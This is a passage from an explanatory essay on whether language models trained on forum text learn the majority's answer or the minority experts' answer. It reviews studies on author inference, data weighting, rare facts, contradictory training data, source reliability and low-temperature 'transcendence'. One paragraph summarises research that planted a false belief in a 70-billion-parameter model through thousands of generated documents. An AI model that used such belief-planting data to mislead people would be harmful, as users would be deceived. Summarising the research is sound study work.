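where the sum runs over kinds of author. With experts right 90% of the time and laypeople 25%, and with e as the probability that the author is an expert, the right answer has probability 0.9e + 0.25(1 − e), or 0.25 + 0.65e.

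| Probability that the author is an expert | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 28% |
| 20% (no clues) | 38% |
| 38.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 100% | 90% |

The right answer becomes the mode once e passes 0.25/0.65, or about 38%. (The share of right posts is also about 38%, by coincidence.) The expert's answer can therefore be the mode even when the author is more likely to be a layperson, because laypeople are sometimes right too.

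A little evidence that the author is an expert is enough to make the right answer the mode. Without clues, the odds of an expert author are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. A phrase that experts use k times as often as laypeople multiplies those odds by k. The right answer is the mode when the odds exceed 0.625 to 1, which requires k above 2.5. Two unrelated phrases that experts each use four times as often would multiply the odds by 16 and raise e, the probability of an expert author, to 80%. Mentioning "lithium plating" might well be enough by itself. These figures assume that a clue changes how likely the author is to be an expert, but not how often experts or laypeople are right.

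Training pushes a model to pick up such clues because they lower the loss. A model that ignored them would have the loss of 0.664 calculated above. One that always distinguished experts from laypeople would have a loss of 0.325 on expert posts and 0.562 on lay posts, for an average of 0.515 across all posts.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model infers properties of a text's likely author and that these inferences shape how it continues the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, applies the idea to forums, arguing that predicting how a discussion will continue requires modelling its participants, including their goals and writing styles. Someone who asks an assistant to answer as a battery engineer is trying to use this modelling, but may get only the engineer's tone.

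*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) reports a controlled test on small models trained on arithmetic written by labelled agents. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. Some agents used the true one at least 80% of the time and others at most 20%. The models were then tested on how they continued equations for agents whose training text had not included the operator in question. If the reliable agents in the data were reliable on every operator, the model produced true equations for a reliable agent and false ones for an unreliable agent. This pattern did not appear if each agent was reliable on different operators.

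They also used simple classifiers to look for the two answers in the model's internal activity. Before the model produced a reply, the classifiers recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent was writing. Their accuracy on an unrelated answer stayed below 50%. The model therefore appears to have computed both answers and selected the one that suited the agent, which would help a developer who later wanted to draw out the minority's view.

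Sources are harder to tell apart in real posts than in Joshi and colleagues' data, which marked each equation with its agent. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers usually train on text without details of its source, so a model has to rely mainly on surface style. Style can mislead, since a confident amateur can write like an engineer. *MAPLE* (2026), which used news text, reports that keeping web addresses in the training text gives a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose valid answers differ by place. Nobody has shown that an address helps a model separate informed from uninformed posters within a single forum, where the address is the same for both.

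Conditioning can also work against the minority. In the battery thread from the cascade model, everyone repeats the shared answer once the first two posters agree. The ideal model would learn this pattern, so after two "yes" posts it would give "yes" a probability of 1 for the third. If a user opens with the popular belief, the model may therefore repeat it with a higher probability than its share of the whole corpus.

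### How real training departs from the ideal

The derivation counts how often a view appears in the training data, which can differ greatly from the number of people who hold it. Someone who answers the same question in fifty threads is counted fifty times. A long post supplies more tokens than a short one and states its author's view more often, though the later statements are partly predictable from the earlier ones. People who read without posting aren't counted.

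Developers then change the counts, commonly by removing near-identical documents, which limits the influence of copied text. *Olmo 3* used a method for its academic PDFs aimed at pairs of documents that are at least 75% similar. But removing duplicates does little about copied opinions. If fifty people read one bad article and repeat its advice in their own words, all fifty posts remain.

Some developers give duplicated documents more weight, up to a limit. In the recipe for *K2-V2* (2025), an open model, a document with two to five copies gets a weight of 3, and the weight rises in steps to 10 for documents with over 1,000 copies. A text that appeared 2,000 times would count ten times as much as one that appeared once. The developers treat duplication as an indirect sign of quality, much as others have treated upvotes.

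Quality scores can have a larger effect. *Olmo 3* sorts web text into 24 topics and decides separately for each how often to repeat the higher-scoring pages. Its example curve discards the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeats the top 5% seven times. *Olmo 3* also chooses each topic's share by training many tiny models on different mixtures, and the resulting mixture contains much more science and software than the web does.

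Whether this helps the minority depends on what the score favours. In our example, the right answer would become the mode if each expert post counted more than 2.5 times as much as each lay post. A clue in the context has the same threshold, since both multiply the odds that the author is an expert. A filter that repeats expert posts seven times and lay posts once would raise the right answer's share from 38% to about 66%. A filter trained on popular explanations, like the DCLM filter, could just as easily lower it.

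Long replies also depart from the ideal because the model is continuing its own text, whereas in training it always continued text that people wrote. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* describes how errors then accumulate and the variety of the generated text drifts away from the level that the training loss would predict. Errors have little chance to accumulate in a one-word answer to the battery question, but a reply of several paragraphs may not reflect the proportions in the corpus even at a temperature of 1.

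### Knowledge that few people wrote down

An ideal model would reproduce even a one-in-a-million answer at the rate it appears in the training text. Real models learn rare facts less well. Because expert knowledge is often rare in text, this is probably the difference from the ideal that most affects whether a model learns the minority's view.

Part of the reason is that the loss is averaged over billions of tokens. A fact that appears in a handful of documents contributes almost nothing to that average, so it provides little training signal. Badhe and colleagues add that a model can often do nearly as well with a generic guess. If few posts mention a particular battery's charging limit, the typical limit for batteries will be a fairly good prediction.

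Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. They inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of educational web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times, and trained small models on the result. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the learning happened between about 10 and 100 exposures. Training with 4-bit arithmetic, which some developers use to save computation, required about 1.5 times as many exposures but raised the overall loss by only 2%, so a developer who watched only the loss would hardly notice what the model had failed to learn.

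A model may fail to learn a fact even after thousands of exposures if other text dominates its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text at different proportions. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Above roughly 30%, its memory improved quickly. They argue that a small model has limited capacity and lowers its loss most by using it for common patterns, until the biographies become frequent enough to be worth storing.

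A difference in frequency may explain why these two results look inconsistent. The 3,000 exposures were spread over 512 billion tokens, or about six per billion, while the facts that Lu and Zhang's models learned appeared 10 to 100 times per billion. The experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that whether a model learns a fact depends on how common the fact is relative to the rest of the training text. Gu and colleagues found that the required share falls steadily as models grow, and that small models do better if the developer rewrites the facts compactly or includes fewer facts and repeats each one more often.

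A failure to store facts no longer explains well why the strongest recent language models get facts about obscure subjects wrong. Many had accepted that explanation after researchers in 2023 found that the models of the time did badly on such facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared, and whether it could recall the fact by asking questions without the passage.

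| Gemini 3 Pro, answering without extended reasoning | Facts from popular pages | Facts from obscure pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The model had stored nearly all the obscure facts but often failed to produce them when asked directly. Letting it reason before answering raised recall by 20 percentage points for obscure facts and 11 for popular ones. This gives some hope of recovering a minority's knowledge. It also fits the earlier point about context, since the model produced the fact when the surrounding text resembled the place where it had learned it. But the obscure facts came from Wikipedia, a source developers tend to favour, and they didn't have to compete with a popular mistake.

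The closest evidence on disputed facts comes from Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They searched web pages with low DCLM filter scores for cases where two sources disagree, and kept 1,094 questions for which independent sources support both answers. One question asks for Mother Teresa's reported date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, gave only one to 45.3%, and failed on the remaining 2.4%.

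Models were more likely to give only one correct answer when more pages supported the more common answer, and more likely to give both when more pages supported the rarer one, a pattern that bears directly on minority views in forums. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of pages supporting the rarer answer was associated with a 15-percentage-point increase in the likelihood of giving both. Pan and colleagues counted pages in a public corpus as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, so these are only associations.

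Here too, a model may have learned an answer that it leaves out. In some cases, a model gave both answers without extended reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it treated one as the consensus and dropped the rarer one. That may have been sensible if the rarer answer was wrong. For 81% of the questions, at least one of the 32 models gave both answers.

### Whether training converges on the majority view

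The claim that likelihood training teaches majority opinion is wrong about the training objective. If 62% of posts give one answer and 38% give another, the loss is lowest when the model assigns the answers those same probabilities, and more training on the same posts does not turn 62% into 100%. The claim is closer to true for a model too small to store what the minority wrote, or for one whose training text contains it too rarely. It can also describe what users see, because a low temperature and a question with no context are enough to hide an answer to which the model assigns 38% probability.

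The derivation applies less well to new questions. Few users repeat the exact wording of a forum thread, so a model has to draw on related text, such as battery manuals, chemistry lessons and other people's posts. Matching frequencies in the data does not determine how the model should combine these sources. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that if right and wrong answers were equally common, a model that only matched frequencies would prefer the right answer exactly half the time, and finds that trained models can depart from this. The 38% in the example is therefore a baseline, and a real model's figure may be higher or lower.

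The loss doesn't depend on whether a post is true, so the same posts would produce the same model if the experts in the example were wrong and the laypeople right. A model can learn that people who write like engineers tend to say no. But to favour their answer when the question gives no clue about who is replying, it needs more than the count of posts, such as other text that fits that answer better or later training that rewards it.

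## Experiments that train models on contradictory answers

Language models apply what they learn from one question to others, so the probability they give an answer can differ from its share of the training text. Konstantin Krestnikov measured this effect in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. Mathematics suits this test because a program can check each answer and list every mistake that could replace it.

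### Scattered errors and a consistent false rule

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, written out step by step. Each appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version, the errors are random. For example, one solution may simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next will contain an unrelated error. In the other version, the errors are coherent. Every incorrect solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

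Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. This comparison is misleading when a problem has many plausible wrong answers. Suppose a problem has twelve, about the average in this corpus, and the model hasn't memorized which one appeared in training. If the model assigns 50% probability to the right answer and splits the rest evenly among the wrong ones, each wrong answer gets about 4%. The right answer is then twelve times as likely as the wrong answer in any comparison, even though the model is equally likely to be right or wrong.

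Krestnikov therefore adds up the wrong answers:

aggregate share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong answer)

The corpus contains one right and one wrong solution to each problem, so a model that matched frequencies would score 50%, however many wrong answers were possible. A score reliably above 50% means the model prefers the right answer for some reason other than its frequency.

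| Model size (parameters) | Random errors, all possible wrong answers counted | Random errors, only the one in the corpus counted | Coherent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest model gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability, nine points more than frequency matching would. That advantage would have been three times as large if only the wrong answer in the corpus had been counted. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, no model preferred the right answer. Its share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. On problems where both solutions have the same length, its share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

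The low figures for small models in the first column don't mean that these models prefer errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a related corpus with no wrong answers, where a perfect model would score 100%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%, but the smallest scored 64.1% because it put about a third of its probability on wrong answers it had never seen. On a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, the largest model scored 59.4%, nearly the same as in the original experiment, and models with 12 million or more parameters preferred correct answers.

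The two kinds of error differ more in their effect on the answers that models write. When the 86-million-parameter models solved 500 new problems by always choosing the most probable token, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained on coherent errors got 35.5%. As at low temperatures, a right answer can more easily be the most probable one when the wrong answers differ from one another.

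### When the model can predict the mistake

A coherent rule differs from random errors in more than one way, so Krestnikov ran another experiment to test whether predictability matters. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the true product plus one of ten fixed amounts. The last digit of one factor determined the amount, so a model could learn to predict the error. He scored models trained on these errors and models trained on random errors against the same list of possible wrong answers. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

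| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Right answer's share across model sizes |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By a pattern the model could learn | 43.1–44.7% |

When the pattern depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn, the share rose to 48–49%. So an error does better when the model can predict it.

This doesn't show that the models came to favour the predictable mistake. At 474 million parameters, the right answer still got about 65% of the probability shared between it and that mistake. Very roughly, the model gave 43% to the right answer, a quarter to the predictable mistake, and a third to the other possible mistakes. A model that was less sure of its multiplication could produce the same figures, and the saved data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

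### Outnumbered answers

Right and wrong answers were equally common in these experiments, unlike in the battery thread. Krestnikov also varied the proportions, using his smallest model for the coherent errors. When coherent errors outnumbered right answers by 60 to 40, the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%. Comparing one right answer with one wrong answer is fair here because the false rule allows only one wrong answer per problem.

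These percentages are the share of problems on which the model ranked the wrong answer first, not the probability it gave that answer. A model that perfectly matched a 60 to 40 split in favor of the wrong answer would rank that answer first every time, so 72% isn't evidence that training exaggerates a majority. It does mean that any advantage the right answer had was usually too weak to overcome the majority.

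Random errors gave a different result. Krestnikov trained the 86-million-parameter model with one, two or four random errors for each right answer.

| Random errors per right answer | Share if the model matched frequencies | Actual share | Actual share, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

When the training data had four wrong solutions for every right one, the model still gave the right answer about a third of the probability. It divided the rest among several wrong answers, so the right answer was often the most probable. Krestnikov concludes that the preference for right answers doesn't shrink as errors increase, but doesn't claim that it grows.

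### What the author withdrew

The paper's title refers to an explanation that its experiments no longer support. According to this explanation, training favours whatever a model can store most compactly. One set of rules covers all the right answers, while a model has to memorise each random error separately. If the explanation is right, false systems that take more space to store should lose more probability.

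In the paper's first version, the main evidence for this came from corpora in which several false rules competed. Going from one false rule to two raised the right answer's success in one-to-one comparisons from 47% to 79%. But the aggregate share went from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came entirely from splitting the wrong answers' probability between two rules. In a later test, Krestnikov made a single false rule longer by having it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and the share at 86 million parameters was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. He has withdrawn the claim that longer false rules lose more, as well as the claims that models actively favour coherent errors and that models of every size prefer right answers to random errors.

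The 55.6% in that test is an exception to the main result. The false rule behind it is very simple, since it only adds a fixed amount to a product, yet models of every size assigned more probability to the right answer. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that would matter. Some coherent errors therefore do end up less probable than the right answer, and nobody knows which properties of an error determine this.

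Perhaps a false rule loses when it conflicts with other things the model has learned. Krestnikov tied coherent errors to checks from other kinds of mathematics, and the right answer then won 60% to 71% of comparisons instead of about half. He didn't measure the aggregate share for those tasks, so this evidence is weaker than that for the main result.

### What follows for forums

The 620 mistaken posts in the worked example resemble the coherent case, so these experiments give no reason to expect a model to assign the right answer a probability much above its 38% share of the posts. If the mistakes had been scattered, the model might assign it somewhat more than its share, in addition to the advantage the right answer would already have at low temperatures.

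These experiments are only partly comparable to forum text. A false rule in the experiments produced wrong answers to thousands of problems, while a misconception about batteries produces a wrong answer to only one question. A model can also work out the right answer to a math problem from rules it learned on other problems, but it can't calculate from the question whether lithium-ion cells need draining. It may still infer this from what it has read about their chemistry.

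Size and design may matter too. Even the largest of these models is tiny compared with a commercial assistant, and a 413-million-parameter model of an older design barely preferred correct answers to random errors (51.2%). Models also showed no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions with names consistently replaced, so that every "France" became "Japan". This extends the result for coherent errors beyond mathematics, but only for models of up to 86 million parameters. *Where Knowledge Collides* found the near-even split described earlier in a similar case, using biographies of 1,000 invented people that disagreed about each person's university and employer.

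Evidence suggests that a much larger model can also learn consistent falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter assistant, on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The documents ranged from news articles to textbooks. The model often used the claim in related tasks and defended it against a second model's objections. It usually kept to the claim even when the researchers told it that its recent training had included something false.

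Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were much more fragile than technical falsehoods that only a specialist would catch, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. Advice to drain a phone battery is closer to the concrete claim. But all the added documents on the topic agreed, so the experiment shows what concentrated false text can do late in training. It is less informative about a corpus that mixes right and wrong posts.

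### Text that looks reliable

Krestnikov kept the style of right and wrong solutions the same, but a forum's engineers often write differently from its other users. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such differences affect what a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and wrote contradictory biographies of each in different styles. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on equal numbers of both versions, then compared the probabilities it gave to plain statements of the conflicting facts.

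Models preferred the newspaper version to the social media version for 60.7% of the facts. They preferred scientific reports to social media by a similar margin, and correctly spelled text to misspelled text for 59.5%. The preference ranged from 77.6% for birth dates to 52.5% for employers, and in tests on the Pythia family of models, it was stronger in larger models. A model can therefore favour the answer it learned from more formal text even when the question contains no stylistic clue, and counting posts would not reveal that advantage.

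However, the models seem to learn this preference from agreement with the majority. Li and colleagues showed this by adding invented newspaper names to the biographies. For some people, they also included further biographies in a neutral style, most of which agreed with one group of newspapers. The model then favoured that group's claims about other people too, for whom each group had only one biography. The usual preference for newspaper style over novels disappeared when the neutral biographies supported both equally, and reversed when nine in ten supported the novels.

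Research on how models represent truth supports the same conclusion. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models learn to distinguish true statements from false ones because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that detects one false claim in a text can lower its loss by assigning a higher probability to another. In news articles, they found that two events labelled "certainly false" appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. This supports their proposal only indirectly, because the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, and the article may be accurate.

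They then trained small models on pairs of facts that were either both right or both replaced at random. The models first memorised the facts and only much later began to separate true pairs from false ones, even when 99% of the pairs were true. In these experiments, the most frequent answer for a given subject counted as true, so the same process could mark a misconception about batteries as true if it were the most common answer. The false answers were random, so the experiments don't cover errors that many people share.

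Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones.

### Personas, brands and labels

Joshi and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that models group reliable authors into a "truthful persona", recognisable by features such as formal style and agreement on certain facts, and can apply it to new topics. Besides the arithmetic test described earlier, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant, on correct answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with misconceptions.

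The share of truthful answers to unrelated test questions rose from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The rise was smaller when human judges rated the answers, from 32% to 58%. The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, and a quarter of the training examples worked as well as the full set. It seems that the model had already learned many of the right answers and that this training made it more likely to give them. The paper notes that "no" is often the correct reply in TruthfulQA, so the model could also have improved partly by disagreeing more often.

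More recent work shows that models learn the reputations of real sources without special training. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied seven models that process images as well as text and found that they rank news brands by credibility. Larger models distinguished more strongly between brands, and their rankings were closer to the human consensus. Between two equally large models, the training corpus mattered most. A consensus about which outlets to trust is itself a majority opinion, but it may serve readers better than majority opinion on a technical subject such as batteries.

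Developers can also label each page with its source during training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports consistent gains from placing each page's web address before its text, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Tests with scrambled addresses helped to show that the main benefit comes from grouping pages by source. Scrambled usernames might similarly help a model connect a battery engineer's posts across threads, but the experiments used only addresses.

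Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them treat the claim as true. An expert who repeats a myth to deny it may therefore help teach it to models. In a small informal follow-up, gabeorosan reports in *gabeorosan's Shortform* that models mostly ignored a plain denial, but accepted the false claim much less when the text attributed the denial to a credible expert or the claim to a known fiction author.

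### Can a clue outweigh the majority?

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model learns to trust sources that agree with its other training data. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about them. The training data also included statements of whom each alias stood for, each beginning with one of two random strings. One string marked statements that agreed with the questions and answers, and the other marked statements that contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any accompanying questions and answers. The model relied more on statements that began with the string that had marked consistent statements earlier.

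In a variation, the strings were accurate for only 95% of the aliases. When a statement with the reliable string contradicted the answers, the model relied on it more than on a statement with the unreliable string that agreed with them. So a learned clue can outweigh contrary evidence about a specific case, though the clue here was unusually clear. On one test, the model did better with a string it had never seen than with the reliable one, which the authors could not explain.

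A careful reader could use people's past accuracy to calculate how much weight their answers deserve. Suppose engineers have been right on 95% of other questions and laypeople on 70%, and that everyone's mistakes are independent. One engineer who says no multiplies the odds of "no" by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Each layperson who says yes multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so three of them multiply the odds by 12.7 and four by 29.6. The engineer should therefore outweigh three laypeople but not four. If the laypeople had all copied one post, fifty of them would count as one.

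None of these training experiments held a source's reputation fixed while increasing the number of posts that contradicted the source, so they can't show how close models come to this calculation. Repetition is a likely weakness. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that repetition in text supplied in the prompt can reverse a model's preference for more credible sources.

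A reputation learned in this way would help a minority only if its members usually agree with the rest of the corpus. Battery engineers probably do, since most of what they write matches manuals and textbooks, and a model could treat them as reliable on the one question where the forum disagrees with them too. Specialists whose whole field contradicts popular belief would benefit less, because the posts that show their expertise would also make them look unreliable.

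## How a model can do better than the people it learned from

A model trained only to imitate people can still outperform every one of them, because people make different mistakes and know different things, and the model learns from them all. Whether it benefits depends on how those mistakes and that knowledge are distributed. Forum members who copy one another often share the same mistakes and knowledge, so the model gains less by combining what they write.

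### Why plain imitation isn't enough

Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for cases where a model's average score on a set of questions is higher than that of the best source in its training data. Their first result is negative. Suppose every source is equally likely to answer any given question, and the model reproduces the sources' answers in exactly the right proportions. Its expected score is then the average of theirs:

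model's score = (score of source 1 + … + score of source k) / k

A model that matches the proportions of answers in its training text is only as accurate as its sources are on average, so it can't be more accurate than the best source. In the worked example, such a model is right 38% of the time, compared with 90% for the experts.

A low temperature removes this limit, because the model then gives the most common answer among the people it learned from. Suppose two people answer a question for which A is right. One says A 40% of the time and B 60%, and the other says A 40% of the time and C 60%. Each is usually wrong, but their combined answers are 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, so a model near temperature zero always says A. If both people had said B 60% of the time, the model would always say B.

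Zhang and colleagues prove that some temperature below 1 lets the model beat the best source if and only if the model would beat it by always giving its most probable answer. Suppose answers are simply right or wrong, and the best poster on a forum is right on 90% of questions. The model can then beat that poster only if the forum's most popular answer is right on more than 90% of them. A forum with a shared misconception on one question in five can't meet that condition, even if its most popular answer is right on all the others.

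The crowd in Simoiu and colleagues' experiment probably didn't meet it either. On a typical subject, the crowd outscored about 87% of its members, so roughly one in eight did as well or better. With only 20 questions per subject, some of those members were surely lucky.

The theorem can also hold when only a small minority knows the answer. Suppose one poster in ten knows the answer to a question with four options, and the other nine guess, splitting evenly among the options. The right answer gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5%, and each wrong answer gets 22.5%, so a model near temperature zero is always right.

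### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site, using only players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw each game as a line of text listing the moves and the result. They never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

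At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. At higher temperatures, this advantage disappeared. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose the move Stockfish ranked best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. It still missed the best move in most positions, but it avoided more of the blunders that decide games between weak players. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues compare this to a player who follows an audience's votes and beats any single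 member as long as most of them don't make a mistake at the same time.

They attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra, scattered mistakes, but players rated 1500 may share more weaknesses. To check this, they measured how varied people's moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves varied less as the rating cap rose, as the explanation predicts.

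This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers three sets of games in which skill and variety changed together, and positions that common come mostly from openings and endgames. All three models also finished near or below 1500, which may be the limit for a small model without the board position as input.

Other chess programs show the same effect. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes nine versions of a program, each trained to predict the moves of players at one level. Every version plays above the level it was trained on. According to the page, this is because each version acts like a committee whose members' mistakes average out.

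Zhang and colleagues also asked language models of up to 7 billion parameters questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. Scattered errors therefore exist in text too. But nobody compared the models with the people who wrote their training data, so we can't tell from this test whether the models did better than those people.

### Averaging out mistakes

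*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this route denoising and adds two others. In selection, a model answers each question as the most competent source would, such as by following lawyers on law and cryptographers on cryptography. In generalisation, it combines facts from different sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

To study the three separately, they built a network of about 54,500 facts linking 25,000 invented people, places and other entities. Each simulated expert believed some of these facts and had false beliefs in place of the rest, such as the wrong birthplace for a person. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs that the experts generated.

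In the denoising test, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made independent mistakes about the others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1. Adding experts helped because it spread the errors over more wrong answers.

If a forum's posters share a misconception, a million more posts in the same proportions would still leave it as the most probable answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* found that training doesn't filter out such a predictable error by itself.

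Herding within a single thread does less harm than a misconception everyone already holds. In the cascade model, a thread settles on the wrong answer about 15.5% of the time. If five threads on the same question develop separately, the chance that at least three settle on the wrong answer is only about 3%, and a model trained on all five can average out the wrong ones. This doesn't work if posters carry answers from one thread to the next.

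Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared scattered and shared errors in labels for text. They deliberately changed some of the 2,818 training labels, then trained a 395-million-parameter model on them to classify short messages, for example by the department that should handle a complaint. A scattered error replaced a label with a wrong one chosen at random, while a shared error replaced it with the one that earlier models most often confused it with. They also trained a much simpler classifier, based on short sequences of words and letters, on the same labels.

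| Wrong labels in training | Main model, scattered errors | Main model, shared errors | Simple classifier, scattered errors | Simple classifier, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3.4 | −7.4 | −6.9 | −10.1 |
| 40% | −8.7 | not tested | −19.5 | −35.1 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Shared errors reduced the main model's accuracy more than twice as much as scattered errors at the same rate, and nearly as much as scattered errors at double the rate. With shared errors, the simple classifier's accuracy fell by more than 33 points, even though most labels were still right.

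The main model's results come from single training runs, and a language model wrote the messages and the original labels. The shared errors were also more plausible than the scattered ones, so some of the extra damage may come from plausibility rather than agreement. On a forum, plausibility and agreement usually go together, because people share mistakes that sound right.

### Following the competent source

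When the right answer isn't the most popular one overall, averaging fails, but selection can still work if competent people write a larger share of the answers on their own subject. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right about 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If each writes half the training text in both fields, a model that matches the proportions of their answers also scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, and beats both even at a temperature of 1.

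This doesn't contradict the negative result, which assumed that every source is equally likely to answer any question. For two sources, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that such a model can beat both only if

average of (score of a − score of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b) > 0

where the average runs over the test questions. In the example, both differences are 0.6 on legal questions and −0.6 on medical ones, so the average is 0.36. If the doctor wrote most of the legal text and the lawyer most of the medical text, it would be negative.

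For their experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the network into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert a different level of knowledge in each. An expert then wrote down a fact with probability

α × (expert's accuracy in that area) + 1 − α

At α = 0, experts write about everything equally often. At α = 1, someone who is right about 30% of an area writes down only 30% of what they believe about it. Accuracy rose throughout the range the researchers tested, from α = 0.8 to 1. With enough experts, the model became nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the network. The model benefited because experts knew different things and wrote less about areas they knew less well.

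We can use the same formula to roughly estimate how much restraint forum users would need. Suppose the 200 experts and 800 laypeople in the worked example each decide on this basis whether to reply.

| α | Experts who reply | Laypeople who reply | Right answers among replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 63% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 40% | 49% |
| 1 | 90% | 25% | 56% |

The right answer becomes the most common one at an α of about 0.85, when experts are 2.5 times as likely to reply as laypeople. Moderators who delete unsupported answers, as on r/AskHistorians, can have the same effect as laypeople choosing not to reply. But on a herding forum, people who know little can repeat the answer above theirs, so not knowing the answer is no reason for them to stay silent.

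Abreu and colleagues recommend selection for cases where non-experts share a misconception, but their experiment appears to have drawn each expert's false beliefs separately. It therefore shows that expertise and restraint help, but doesn't test whether they help when a large group agrees on one wrong answer.

A more direct test comes from people paid to label text, whose reliability varies widely. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tuned models on such labels while estimating how far to trust each person. They assume that a person's label has the probability

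β × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K

where β is the person's reliability and K is the number of possible labels. Training adjusts the model and every β together. If someone's labels look random to the model, their β falls, and their labels then have little influence on what the model learns. The method needs to know who supplied each label, but not which labels are right.

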